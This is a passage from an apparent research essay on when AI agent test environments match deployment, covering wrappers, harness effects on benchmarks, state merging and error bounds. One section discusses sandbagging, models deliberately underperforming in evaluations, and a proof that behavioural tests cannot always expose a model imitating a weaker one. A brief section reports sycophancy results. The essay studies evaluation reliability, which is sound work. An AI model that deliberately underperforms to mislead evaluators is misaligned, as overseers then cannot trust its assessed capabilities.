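So far, the agent's actions have affected its payoff but not its signals. A coding agent's actions affect both. Restarting a server, for example, may erase the evidence of what was wrong. This makes it harder to copy a policy designed for another environment. Suppose that policy begins with a restart, which wipes the logs in the agent's environment but not in the other one. The agent may then lack the information to copy the next step, even if it started with better reports. Renou and Venel therefore require a single garbling that both reproduces the other experiment's signals and leads to actions that keep enough information coming in.

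For interactive environments, a more convenient device is a *wrapper*, a program that sits between the agent and the environment. At each step, it receives the agent's action, translates it into an action for the environment, receives the outcome, and translates that into an outcome for the agent. It can use random numbers and store everything that has passed through it, but it has no access to future actions or outcomes.

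A wrapper may alter what the agent sees but not what happens. Suppose restarting a stand-in server prints "done" but repairs nothing. A wrapper could make the later test runs pass as often as they should, but the server would still be faulty, and code released on it would fail. A wrapper could also falsify the rewards, which are part of the outcome, by replacing every 0 with a 1. Imitation therefore has to preserve the *consequences* too, meaning whatever the evaluator cares about, such as whether the released code works.

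Environment A can *imitate* environment B if some wrapper around A gives the same joint probabilities as B for what the agent sees and for the consequences, whatever actions the agent takes. The imitation is *two-way* if B can also imitate A, and *one-way* if it cannot.

The early display can imitate the late one, because a wrapper can hold back the answer until the agent has pressed, but the late display cannot imitate the early one. Two-way imitation holds between a server and a copy whose replies have "pass" and "fail" swapped, because the same wrapper can swap the words back in either direction. One-way imitation also holds when two environments have hidden states that are the same and change in the same way, and differ only in that one gives noisier observations at each step. A wrapper can add noise to the clearer observations to imitate the noisier environment. *Structural Results for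 Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) compares the best performance an agent can achieve in each environment of such a pair.

If A can imitate B through a wrapper, any policy for B combined with that wrapper is a policy for A. Every distribution of consequences that an agent can achieve in B is therefore also achievable in A. If deployment can imitate the test, a success in the test shows that the same success is possible in deployment, though perhaps only for an agent that does the wrapper's work itself. If the test can imitate deployment, anything achievable in deployment is also achievable in the test. If each can imitate the other, the same distributions of consequences are achievable in both.

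### The identical-interface result

This use of wrappers relies on the claim that two environments with equal interfaces are interchangeable for every agent. The full claim has two parts and concerns two environments, with interfaces p and q, that accept the same actions and return outcomes from the same set.

1. If p and q are equal, every policy gives every history the same probability in both environments.
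2. If p and q differ, some policy gives some history different probabilities.

The brain-in-the-vat argument took for granted that a history's probability splits into a policy factor and the interface. To prove that it does, build up a history one step at a time. The agent picks a₁ with probability π(a₁), where π is its policy, and the environment returns y₁ with probability p(y₁ | a₁). The agent then picks a₂ in the light of both, and so on. The probability of the whole history is the product

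π(a₁) × p(y₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁, y₁) × p(y₂ | a₁, a₂, y₁) × … × p(yₜ | a₁, …, aₜ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each outcome factor is a ratio of two entries in the interface. The factor for y₂, for example, is p(y₁, y₂ | a₁, a₂) divided by p(y₁ | a₁). When all these factors are multiplied together, everything cancels except p(y₁, …, yₜ | a₁, …, aₜ). The rest is the policy factor, so the first part follows. (If a denominator is zero, the history has probability zero in both.)

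The probabilities an interface lists for fixed action sequences also apply when an agent chooses each action as it goes, because the environment's response depends on which actions the agent took and not on why it took them. Suppose an agent runs a test on the two-state server, restarts the server if the test fails, and then runs the test again. The history "fail, done, pass" has probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45, both on the server and on the tally that replaces it.

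For the second part, suppose p and q give different probabilities to some sequence of actions and outcomes. A script with no intelligence can issue those actions in order, regardless of the outcomes. It produces the sequence with the probability given by p in one environment and by q in the other, so the distributions of records differ. When the fair coin replaced the server, a script that ran the test twice would have been enough, because its two results agree 82 percent of the time on the server and 50 percent of the time on the coin. If each environment is equally likely, someone who sees only whether the results agree can identify the environment 66 percent of the time.

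If there are finitely many possible actions, a policy that picks every action at random would give different records for any two different interfaces, although the difference could be far too small to find in practice. *Device-independent quantum key distribution* (2010) likewise concludes that two systems are the same if no distinguisher has any advantage in telling them apart.

The result does not restrict how the test environment works internally. Lanzenberger and Maurer give the example of a random function in *Coupling of Random Systems*. One program draws the function's entire table before any questions are asked, while another draws each answer when it is first requested and repeats it from then on. Someone who sees only the answers cannot tell the programs apart. A test environment could likewise write a file only when the agent opens it, as long as the contents have the right probabilities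 given everything the agent has already seen.

If two environments are indistinguishable, putting both in the same wrapper keeps them indistinguishable. Any agent that could tell the wrapped environments apart could run the wrapper itself and tell the originals apart. *Oblivious-Transfer Amplification* makes this argument for cryptographic systems.

The proof uses two assumptions about how the agent and environment are connected. One is that each outcome depends only on the actions so far, the past outcomes, and the environment's own randomness. *Indistinguishability of Random Systems* (Maurer, 2002) builds this into the definition of a random system. An environment that also responded to the agent's private reasoning would violate the assumption, unless the reasoning counted as an action.

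The other assumption is that the agent's private randomness is independent of the environment's. Suppose an environment hides a random bit and the agent guesses it by drawing its own random bit. Based on the interface, the guess should be right half the time. But if both bits come from the same random number generator with the same seed, the guess could be right every time. In a copy of the environment with an independent seed, the guess would be right only half the time, even though the copy has the same interface as the original.

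## Do equal opportunities mean equal behaviour?

When two environments with different interfaces can imitate each other through wrappers, the same results are achievable in both, but an agent may need a different policy in each. A particular agent may lack the policy it needs, and AI models often do.

### A reversible recoding

Suppose the monitoring program in deployment prints its 80 percent report in plain English. In the test, it prints the same report in a cipher that shifts every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so "healthy" becomes "urnygul" and "faulty" becomes "snhygl". Shifting the letters another thirteen places restores the original, so a single wrapper can translate in both directions, and the two reports are Blackwell equivalent. An agent that knows the cipher can guess the server's condition correctly 80 percent of the time from either report.

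Consider two agents that do not know the cipher. A strict agent releases its software only if it reads "healthy", while a lax agent releases unless it reads "faulty". They behave identically in deployment because the report there is always one word or the other, and both release on 20 percent of faulty servers. In the test, the strict agent never releases anything and the lax agent always does. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the strict agent is perfectly safe and that the lax agent is reckless.

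This is consistent with Blackwell's theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable policy exists. In the cipher example, let f be the recoding and π a policy for plain text. The policy that achieves the same results in the test is

π′(a | f(y₁), …, f(yₜ)) = π(a | y₁, …, yₜ).

But the evaluator runs π, and what π does with enciphered text could be anything.

### The same tasks in a different form

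Language models can cope with some recodings. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) tested whether models could work out the state of a game several steps ahead from formal rules. Replacing the names in the rules with placeholders, dictionary words or random strings reduced performance only mildly, averaged over 35 games. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) found larger losses when it obscured the wording of reasoning problems without changing their logic. GPT-5's performance fell by 27 percent on average with a plain prompt and 18.7 percent with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that even changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

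*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the cipher for agents that use tools. A model learns about its tools from a *schema*, a list of functions with their names, descriptions and arguments. The researchers rewrote the schema of a simulated environment in 31 ways, and a program translated the calls in each version back into the same underlying actions. Nine open-weight models attempted the same 2,748 tasks under the original schema and all 31 rewrites, and two closed models attempted them under 13 of these schemas. Success rates ranged from zero to 97 percent.

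Some of these schemas are more than recodings, because they split one action into several calls that depend on each other. A stricter recoding merges all the functions for one kind of work into a single tool and turns the function's name into an argument. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved 77 percent of the tasks with the original schema and 36 percent with the merged one. Yet it solved 78 percent when the researchers deleted the tool descriptions, which, unlike merging, removes information. The amount of information in the schema was a poor predictor of this model's performance.

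In some of the failures with merged tools, the model chose the right action but wrote it as a call to the old function, which no longer existed. The environment returned an error message, and the model often failed to recover.

Newer models did better, but the scores of the two closed ones, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, still varied by 32 points between equivalent schemas. The merged schema did not itself limit what models could achieve, since Qwen3-4B solved about 79 percent of the tasks with merged tools after reinforcement learning on a mixture of schemas that included the merged one. This training helped little with kinds of change that the model had not practised.

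### The same model in a different harness

A *harness* is the software that presents the environment to a model and carries out the model's actions. It can count as part of the environment or part of the agent, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats this boundary as a choice for each study. Changing the harness changes the interface if the agent is the model alone, and changes the agent if the agent is the model and harness together. Either way, the identical-interface result no longer applies.

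CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. In December 2025 its developers reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent with their standard harness and 78 percent with Claude Code, a harness from the model's developer. The older Opus 4.1 did better with the standard harness, scoring 51 percent, compared with 42 percent with Claude Code. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists only one run of 45 tasks for each score, so the four-task gap for Opus 4.1 could be chance. The gap for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks.

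Other evidence suggests that the best harness depends on the model. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four harnesses with four models and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed from model to model, although the OpenCode harness was best overall.

This limits what a leaderboard can show about a model. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of models alone, which should hold whatever the harness, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even infinitely many more tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the number of harnesses would still be small.

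Harnesses can also change propensities. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three harnesses, and collected 60,112 scored answers. Two of the harnesses changed the average safety score across models and benchmarks by less than two points. The third, which splits a question among several calls to the model and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

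That average combines changes in opposite directions. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On the same questions, switching to the third harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. An evaluator could not correct for this by adding the same constant to every model's score. However, the harness usually dropped the multiple-choice options before passing a question on, and only the final step received them, so this isn't a pure case of recoding.

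### What a one-way comparison proves

Often the test and deployment do not carry equivalent information, and only one can imitate the other. This one-way relation can still give a bound on what is achievable. Let V(E) be the best result any policy can achieve in environment E, and let v(E) be the result a particular agent gets there. Then v(E) ≤ V(E) for every agent.

If the test shows less than deployment, deployment can imitate the test, and therefore

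v(test) ≤ V(test) ≤ V(deployment).

So success in the test gives a lower bound on what is achievable in deployment. Suppose the test provides reports that are right 65 percent of the time, and deployment provides reports that are right 80 percent of the time. If an agent follows its reports in the test and is right 65 percent of the time, the evaluator can conclude that some agent could be right at least 65 percent of the time in deployment. The best possible figure in deployment is 80 percent.

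An evaluator does not need a representative sample to show that something is possible. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only estimates of average performance require large samples. When there are only a few long attempts, people can also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the capability in question, such as a CAPTCHA.

But the bound does not guarantee that the tested agent will be right 65 percent of the time in deployment. The better reports might come in a form it cannot read. It might also handle them badly, like the underreacting agent in Whitmeyer's example, which earned less with the more informative signal.

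Now swap the signals, so that the test provides the 80 percent report and deployment the 65 percent one. The test can imitate deployment, which gives

V(deployment) ≤ V(test).

The best achievable result in the test, V(test), is an upper bound for deployment. The evaluator observes only v(test), the result a particular agent gets. That result cannot exceed V(test) either, but it can be above or below V(deployment), the best achievable result in deployment. For example, an agent that ignores the reports and always answers "healthy" is right 50 percent of the time in the test, although 65 percent is achievable in deployment.

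For a problem this small, the evaluator can calculate V(test) without running any agent. For a real coding task, the calculation often gives a useless 100 percent, because one possible policy is to type the correct solution without reading anything. To show that a model is not dangerous, a developer usually needs a limit on what that particular model can do, for example that it cannot break into a certain kind of network. A poor test result supports such a limit only if the model was performing at its best.

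Weak prompting can easily prevent this. Qwen3-4B solved 36 percent of the tasks with merged tools, but this understated its ability. It solved 64 percent when Liu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt explaining how to call the merged tool, which was still below the 77 percent it solved with the original schema. Under another schema, which required the agent to look up functions before using them, a single sentence raised its success from 7 to 52 percent. The same thing happens with established benchmarks. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the models' performance improved significantly, according to the changelog on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

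A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared models for another to examine. In the first phase, the examiners read transcripts, tried prompts meant to bring out hidden abilities and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They misjudged all but one model.

Mahran proves that tests of behaviour alone cannot always distinguish a model from a weaker one. If a model can tell apart every pair of inputs that the weaker model can, there is a rule by which it could give exactly the weaker model's answers. The reverse is impossible, because a model that cannot tell two inputs apart has to treat them alike, and will get at least one wrong if they need different answers. The proof shows only that the imitating rule exists. A real model might be unable to find it or carry it out, and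 an imperfect imitation would leave differences. Those differences would not show that the model was hiding anything, because an honest model could behave in the same way.

### Getting propensity claims back

A developer who knows the exact wrapper can install it to turn an imitation into an identical interface. If the test shows the agent more than deployment does, the developer installs the wrapper on the test. In the example with the swapped signals, the wrapper would flip a quarter of the test's 80 percent reports at random, and the agent would then behave in the test as it does in deployment.

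If the test shows the agent less than deployment does, the developer has to put the wrapper on deployment, so that the live system gives the agent only what it had in the test. The agent's behaviour then carries over, but it has to work with 65 percent reports when 80 percent reports are available. If each environment can imitate the other, the developer can wrap either one, and for the cipher it makes sense to decipher the test.

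Without the wrapper, hardly any propensity claim holds for every agent. The exceptions are claims that hold because agents are unable to do otherwise. For example, if the test can imitate deployment, and no policy can cause a data leak in more than 10 percent of test sessions, then no agent will cause one in more than 10 percent of deployment sessions, whatever its inclinations. The table lists what follows from each kind of match if the match is exact and there is no wrapper.

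| Match | Capability claims for every agent | Propensity claims for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical interface | Each policy achieves the same results in both environments | Whatever the agent does in the test, it does equally often in deployment |
| Two-way wrappers | The same results are achievable in both, perhaps by different policies | Only that no rate in deployment exceeds the highest achievable in the test |
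| Test shows less | Any result achieved in the test is achievable in deployment | None |
| Test shows more | No result in deployment can beat the best achievable in the test | Only that no rate in deployment exceeds the highest achievable in the test |

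## How small can an exact replacement be?

How much an evaluator can save depends on how far the environment can shrink without changing its interface. A deck of four different cards, two red and two black, is small enough to work this out in full.

The agent has two actions. "Move" shows the colour of the front card and puts that card at the back. "Shuffle" puts the deck in random order and returns only the word "done". The deck starts shuffled. It has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, but the agent sees only the cards' colours.

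### Transducers and merging

A *transducer* is a machine with hidden states. At each step it takes in an action, returns an outcome and moves to a new state, which may be the same as the old one. Its starting state has probabilities p(s₀), and a rule κ(y, s′ | a, s) gives the probability that it returns outcome y and moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Adding up over all paths through the hidden states gives the interface:

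p(y₁, …, yₜ | a₁, …, aₜ) = Σ p(s₀) κ(y₁, s₁ | a₁, s₀) … κ(yₜ, sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₋₁).

*From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) proves that every interface whose outcomes do not depend on future actions has a transducer that produces it. One construction that always works is to use the whole history so far as the transducer's state. Rosas and colleagues compare the result to Funes, a Borges character who cannot forget anything. This transducer's memory grows at every step, so an evaluator would want a smaller one.

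The standard way to shrink a transducer is *bisimulation*, a merging of states that produce the same outcomes and move to the same merged states with the same probabilities. Two states s and s′ can share a group if, for every action a, every outcome y and every group C,

Σ κ(y, s″ | a, s) = Σ κ(y, s″ | a, s′),

where both sums run over the states s″ in C.

This has to hold for each outcome separately. Suppose one state returns "pass" and moves to a healthy server, or returns "fail" and moves to a faulty one, with equal probability. Another state pairs "pass" with the faulty server and "fail" with the healthy one. Both states return each outcome and move to each server with the same probabilities, but a "pass" leads to different servers. The definition printed in *AI in a vat* adds up the transition probabilities over all outcomes, so it would let these two states merge, although a proof in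 the appendix uses the stricter condition.

To find the largest possible merging, start with all states in one group and separate any states that give some outcome different probabilities. Then split any group whose members differ in their probability of both returning some outcome and moving into some group. Repeat this second step until no group splits.

For the deck, the first round separates the 12 orders that start with a red card from the 12 that start with a black one. The second round separates orders by the colour of their second card, which makes four groups, and the third by the colour of their third card, which makes six. The first three colours determine the fourth, so the splitting stops there. Shuffling never causes a split, because the chance of reaching any given group is the same from every order. The 24 orders end up in six groups of four, one for each colour arrangement: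 RRBB, RBRB, RBBR, BRRB, BRBR and BBRR.

The six-state model has the same interface as the full deck, so every agent produces the same records with both. No ordinary model with fewer states can do this. Suppose an agent shuffles, moves four times and sees RRBB. The cards then repeat in the same order, so the next four moves are certain to show RRBB again. An exact replacement must therefore be in a state that produces RRBB with certainty. The same is true for each of the other five arrangements, and no state can produce two different sequences with certainty, so the replacement needs at least six states.

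### States that an agent could work out

Just after a shuffle, the agent cannot know which of the six states the model is in. An evaluator might prefer a model whose state the agent could compute from its history, because that state would show what the agent could have known when it acted. Such a model needs a separate state for every distinct set of predictions about the future.

| Colours seen since the last shuffle | Arrangements still possible | States needed |
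|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 1 |
| R or B | Three in either case | 2 |
| RB or BR | Two in either case | 2 |
| RR, BB, or three or more cards | One | 6 |

If the first card is red, it goes to the back, behind one red and two black cards, so the deck is now RBBR, BRBR or BBRR. If the next card is black, the deck is then RBRB or BRRB. If the next card is red, both remaining cards are black and the deck must be BBRR. After three cards the agent always knows the whole arrangement, and further moves only rotate it. This makes 11 states. No two of them can be merged, because the probability of some sequence of four colours differs between any two.

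These 11 states form the deck's *epsilon-transducer*. For any interface, the epsilon-transducer has one state for each class of equivalent histories. Two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under all future actions. Nix Barnett and James Crutchfield introduced the construction in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014).

Rosas and colleagues call a model *predictive* if its state carries no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. They prove that merging states reduces every predictive model to the epsilon-transducer, which is therefore the smallest predictive model and, apart from the names of its states, the only one of its size. This holds because each state of a predictive model must give the same predictions as any history that leads to it. Merging states with the same predictions therefore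 leaves one state for each class of histories that share those predictions.

Agents can therefore have different theories of the hidden world and still make the same predictions. An agent that tracks all 24 orders and one that tracks only colour arrangements would end up with the same 11 states of knowledge if they reasoned perfectly.

The epsilon-transducer can be much larger than the environment it replaces. For example, each value of the tally that replaced the two-state server gives a different probability of a pass, so the epsilon-transducer needs a state for every whole number, plus one for the time after a restart.

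### Why colour counts are not enough

For the first four moves, the agent needs only the numbers of red and black cards seen since the last shuffle to predict the next colour. After one red card, for example, the next card is red with probability 1/3. There are nine possible pairs of these counts.

But the fifth move shows the first card again. By then the counts are two and two, whichever colour came first, so a model that keeps only the counts can do no better than show red or black with equal probability. An agent that compares its first and fifth cards will find that they always match with the real deck, but match only half the time with the count model. (An agent that had forgotten the first card by then would notice nothing.)

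Rosas and colleagues make this mistake in their own card example. Their robot also puts the front card at the back, and they treat the counts since the last shuffle as the only relevant information. They give the deck 13! orders and the count model roughly 13² states. A standard 52-card deck would have 52! orders and 27² = 729 pairs of counts. The count model would fail at the 53rd move after a shuffle, but it would work if the robot set each card aside until the next shuffle.

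An exact ordinary model of the 52-card deck needs a state for each colour arrangement, by the same argument as for four cards. The epsilon-transducer needs almost twice as many. For a deck with equal numbers of red and black cards and N colour arrangements, it has N − 1 states in which the agent is still uncertain of the arrangement and N in which the agent knows it, or 2N − 1 in total.

| What the model keeps | States, 4 cards | States, 52 cards | Same interface as the deck? |
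|---|---|---|---|
| The full order | 24 | about 8 × 10⁶⁷ | Yes |
| The colour arrangement | 6 | about 5 × 10¹⁴ | Yes |
| What the history reveals | 11 | about 10¹⁵ | Yes |
| Colour counts since the last shuffle | 9 | 729 | No |

The error does not affect the general theory. The definition of the epsilon-transducer keeps the histories "red, black" and "black, red" apart, because they lead to different predictions for the fifth card.

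### When merging stops too early

No two of the 11 states can merge, but a model with six states has the same interface. The other five are *mixtures*. For example, the state just after a shuffle gives the same predictions as a random choice among the six known arrangements. An evaluator can delete a mixture and redirect every move into it to the states that make it up, in the right proportions. Cakir, Saleemi and Zimmermann (2021), in *On the Theory of Stochastic Automata*, prove that repeating this step leads to an equivalent model in which no state is a mixture of others. For the deck, this produces the six-state model, but the agent can no longer always compute which state the model is in.

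Bisimulation can also miss states that behave identically. In one of Cakir and colleagues' examples, which works like a set of coins, there are four states:

- State 1 shows heads with probability 1/3, then moves to state 3 or 4 with equal probability.
- State 2 shows heads with probability 2/3, then does the same.
- State 3 shows heads with probability 1/2, then moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability.
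- State 4 shows heads with probability 1/2 and never changes.

States 3 and 4 both produce the sequences of a fair coin, because the biases of states 1 and 2 cancel out. Bisimulation does not merge them, because they move to different states. An evaluator who compares whole sequences of outcomes can merge them, leaving three states. The merged state is an equal mixture of states 1 and 2, so the evaluator can remove it too, leaving two.

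A more general measure of redundancy covers all these cases. In a model with n states, each sequence of actions and outcomes gives a column of n numbers, which are the probabilities of getting those outcomes from each state. The *canonical dimension* is the largest number of columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. It is 6 for both the six-state model of the deck and the 11-state model.

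Rosas and colleagues state that if a model's canonical dimension equals its number of states, no smaller transducer has the same interface. This needs a further condition. Suppose a server stays either up forever or down forever, and its initial state is "up". The two states give two independent columns, but a model with the single state "up" has the same interface. The statement is true if histories can also single out each state, as four moves do for the deck. Rosas and colleagues cite a proof by Cakir and colleagues, but it shows only that no two of the model's states are equivalent.

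### Negative probabilities

For some environments, every ordinary model has more states than the canonical dimension. One such environment has two drawers that each hold a red or a black ball. The agent can set the drawers to any of the four combinations. It can also open the left or the right drawer, which shows the ball inside and then refills both drawers at random.

An ordinary model needs four states here, because the result of opening either drawer is certain once the agent has set them, and any two combinations differ in at least one drawer. But the canonical dimension is only 3. The agent never sees both balls from the same filling, so its predictions depend on only two numbers, the chance of red in the left drawer and the chance of red in the right. The third dimension comes from the requirement that probabilities sum to 1.

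A model with three states is possible if it can use *quasi-probabilities*, numbers that sum to 1 but may be negative. Drop the state in which both balls are black, and replace it with these weights on the other three:

| State | Weight | Red on the left? | Red on the right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left red, right black | 1 | Yes | No |
| Left black, right red | 1 | No | Yes |
| Both red | −1 | Yes | Yes |

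The chance of red is then 1 − 1 = 0 on both the left and the right, as it should be when both balls are black. Rosas and colleagues show that a model with quasi-probabilities can always be made smaller if it has more states than its canonical dimension, and they give a practical algorithm for doing so. For ordinary models, they know of no general algorithm that reaches the canonical dimension, even when that is possible. The deck has a canonical dimension of 6 and already has a model with six states, so negative weights would not help.

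Nobody can draw a state with probability −1, so the three-state model has no sequence of hidden states for the evaluator to inspect. It can still serve as a test environment because its outcome probabilities are never negative. A program can update the three weights at each step, calculate the probability of each outcome and draw one. But it must store three numbers, while a program for the ordinary model stores only which of four states it is in, so fewer states do not necessarily mean less memory.

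### Size against interpretability

A larger model is often more useful than the smallest one for understanding what an agent did. Suppose an agent sees a red card and then a black one, bets that the next card is red, and loses. The six-state model records that the deck was BRRB. The 11-state model records that the agent could not have known whether the deck was BRRB or RBRB, so the bet was a fair gamble. An evaluator who wants to distinguish bad luck from bad judgement would prefer the larger model.

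Evaluators may also want to trace a bad outcome to its origin by running a model backwards. Rosas and colleagues prove that this works only if the current state and the last action settle the probabilities of the previous state, whatever else the agent did. The six-state model meets this condition. Before a move, the arrangement was the current one turned back by one card, and before a shuffle all six were equally likely. The 11-state model does not meet it, since the state before a shuffle depends on how many moves the agent had made. (Rosas and colleagues say that shuffling makes their own card example irreversible, but this can only be true if the deck does not start in random order.)

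Splitting a large model into parts can also make it easier to read. Boyd and colleagues describe a solar-powered Mars rover that receives motor commands and returns camera images and battery readings. A single transducer would need a state for every combination of position, weather and battery charge. The same interface can be produced by three connected transducers, where one turns motor commands into images, one generates the weather, and one computes the battery's voltage from the sunlight and the power the motors use. If each had 100 states, the single transducer would have a million. The number of combinations stays the same, but each part has a short description and an obvious meaning.

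Boyd and colleagues also give a test for whether some of a model's variables can form a separate part. They pass if, once the part's current state and future inputs are known, its past provides no further information about its future. The method covers only networks without feedback between the parts, and the same model may split in more than one way.

### Checking that two models match

An evaluator who has two finite models can check whether their interfaces are equal. Edward Moore studied the question for deterministic machines in 1956, and Wen-Guey Tzeng published an efficient algorithm for probabilistic ones in 1992. In Cakir and colleagues' version of the result, two models with m and n states have equal interfaces if they agree on all sequences of up to m + n − 1 steps.

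To see why, we can combine the states of the two models into one list of m + n states and write the same columns of probabilities as for the canonical dimension. Multiplying a sequence's column by a fixed matrix gives the column for that sequence with one more step at the beginning. So if sequences of some length add no new independent columns, longer ones won't either. The empty sequence provides one column, and at most m + n columns can be independent, so the number of independent columns must stop growing within m + n − 1 steps.

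For the 24-order and six-state models of the deck, this means sequences of up to 29 steps. Each step has three possible results (a red card, a black card or "done"), so there are about 7 × 10¹³ sequences of that length. Linear algebra makes it unnecessary to list them:

1. Start with a column of ones, the column for the empty sequence.
2. Multiply each column in the collection by the matrix for each possible pair of action and outcome.
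3. Add any result that is not a weighted sum of columns already in the collection, and repeat until there are no new ones.
4. For each column in the collection, check that the starting probabilities of both models give the same total.

For these two models, the collection stops growing at six columns, after 18 multiplications, and every total matches.

The count model fails the same check. It agrees with the deck on every sequence of up to four steps, so an evaluator who stopped there would accept it. But the five-step sequence RRBBR has probability 1/6 with the deck and 1/12 with the count model.

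The check requires complete tables of probabilities for both models, so the evaluator needs a full model of deployment. The check can prove that a small simulator matches a detailed one, but not that the detailed one matches reality. Nobody has such a table for live code and services, and even a computer with one megabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight million possible states. Records of real sessions cannot replace the table, because a difference might appear only after a sequence of actions that no agent has tried. If evaluators estimate the probabilities from such records, the estimates will be slightly off, so even a good copy will almost certainly fail the check.

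## What does a nearly exact replacement guarantee?

How much a slightly inaccurate test environment could mislead an evaluator depends on the kind of error, the length of the session and how rare the behaviour is. An error bound that is tight enough for a single decision can become too loose to be useful after a few hundred steps.

### Measuring the error

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each individual result. When the fair coin replaced the two-state server for two test runs, the probability of each of the four possible results was off by 0.16, so the distance is 0.32. The probability that the two runs agree differs by this amount.

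This distance is suited to propensity claims. If an agent's test and deployment records are 0.02 apart, the frequency of any event that shows up in the records, such as a data leak or a false report, can differ by at most two percentage points. Rosas and colleagues require identical interfaces, which is the case where the distance is zero for every agent.

Capability claims need a different measure, because an agent may be able to achieve the same results from signals that look nothing alike. The *deficiency* of experiment P with respect to experiment Q is the smallest error left after garbling P to imitate Q as well as possible:

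δ(P, Q) = min over K of max over s of TV(PK(· | s), Q(· | s)),

where TV is the total variation distance, K is any noise matrix and s is any state. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, explains that the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced this number to deal with experiments that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. It is zero when Q is a garbling of P. Blackwell's example of a signal with probabilities 0.25, 0.51 and 0.75 just failed to be a garbling of another signal. The deficiency is only 0.005, because noise can produce 0.255, 0.505 and 0.755.

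Le Cam's randomisation criterion of 1964 turns the deficiency δ(P, Q) into a guarantee about decisions with losses between 0 and 1. The deficiency is at most ε exactly when, for every such decision and every rule for acting on Q, some rule for acting on P has an average loss at most ε higher than the Q rule's in every state. One direction follows from the imitation argument for Blackwell's theorem. If an agent with P imitates Q with an error of ε, the distribution of its actions differs from that of an agent with Q by at most ε, and so does its average loss.

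The 80 percent signal and the half-blank signal, neither of which dominates the other, have a positive deficiency in each direction:

- To imitate the 80 percent signal with the half-blank one, pass on the revealed reports and replace each blank with a coin toss. The result is right 75 percent of the time instead of 80, an error of 0.05. No noise can do better, because an agent that has to guess the state is right with probability 0.80 using one signal and 0.75 using the other.
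- To imitate the half-blank signal with the 80 percent one, blank out half of the reports at random. On a healthy server, the output is "healthy" 40 percent of the time, "faulty" 10 percent and blank 50 percent. The target is 50, 0 and 50, so the error is 0.10.

The choice between acting and abstaining confirms the second figure if a wrong act has a payoff of −4. The agent earns an average of 0.5 with the half-blank signal and 0 with the 80 percent signal. Payoffs range from −4 to 1, so the shortfall of 0.5 is a tenth of the range.

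If the test provides the 80 percent signal and deployment the half-blank one, whatever an agent achieves in the test is therefore achievable in deployment to within 5 percent of the range of payoffs. This bound does not predict what the tested agent will do. For example, if deployment provides the 80 percent report and the test provides the same report with the words "healthy" and "faulty" swapped, the deficiency is zero in both directions, but the total variation distance between the reports is 0.6 in either state.

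### How errors build up over a session

Suppose that after any history and any next action, the test's distribution of outcomes is within total variation distance d of deployment's. For every agent, the records of T steps are then at most

1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

apart. To see why, imagine running the same agent in both environments side by side, with the same random choices. As long as the two histories agree, the agent takes the same action in both, and it is possible to draw the two outcomes together so that they match with probability at least 1 − d. The records are therefore still identical after T steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ. An event can differ in frequency only because of sessions in which the records have come apart.

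With d = 0.001 and T = 500, the bound is about 0.39. A harm rate of 1 percent in the test could then be about 40 percent in deployment. To lower the bound to 0.01 for sessions of this length, d must be about 0.00002.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves a bound of the same form for systems with hidden states and shows that it cannot be improved in general. In its example, something that never happens in one system has a fixed chance of happening at every step in the other. A live service might have a 0.1 percent chance of failing at each step, while its simulated copy never fails. Then 39 percent of 500-step deployment sessions would include a failure, and no test session would. An agent that does damage only after such a failure would look harmless in the test.

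Other errors of the same size have much less effect. If a fair coin replaces one that lands heads with probability 0.501, d is again 0.001, but after 500 tosses the records are only about 0.018 apart. Chance variation in the number of heads hides most of the difference.

The condition on d covers every history, including those that no agent has produced yet. Measured error rates are averages, and a simulator can have a low average error while being badly wrong after particular actions, such as when it answers "done" to a restart but leaves the server faulty. For one known agent, averages are enough, because the distance between its records is at most the sum, over all steps, of the average error along the histories it produces in the test. Five hundred steps with an average error of 0.001 give a bound of 0.5. But an agent that restarts the server more often may have a larger average error.

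### Bounds from the structure of the environment

An evaluator with a detailed model of deployment can get a value for d by merging states that are nearly alike. In an *approximate bisimulation* with error d, paired states look the same from outside, and if one moves into any given set of states with probability p, the other moves to states paired with members of that set with probability at least p − d. Bian and Abate prove their bound for systems without an agent, and note that it extends to systems with one if the condition holds for every action. For finite models, an algorithm can find all such pairs in time that grows no faster than the seventh power of the number of states.

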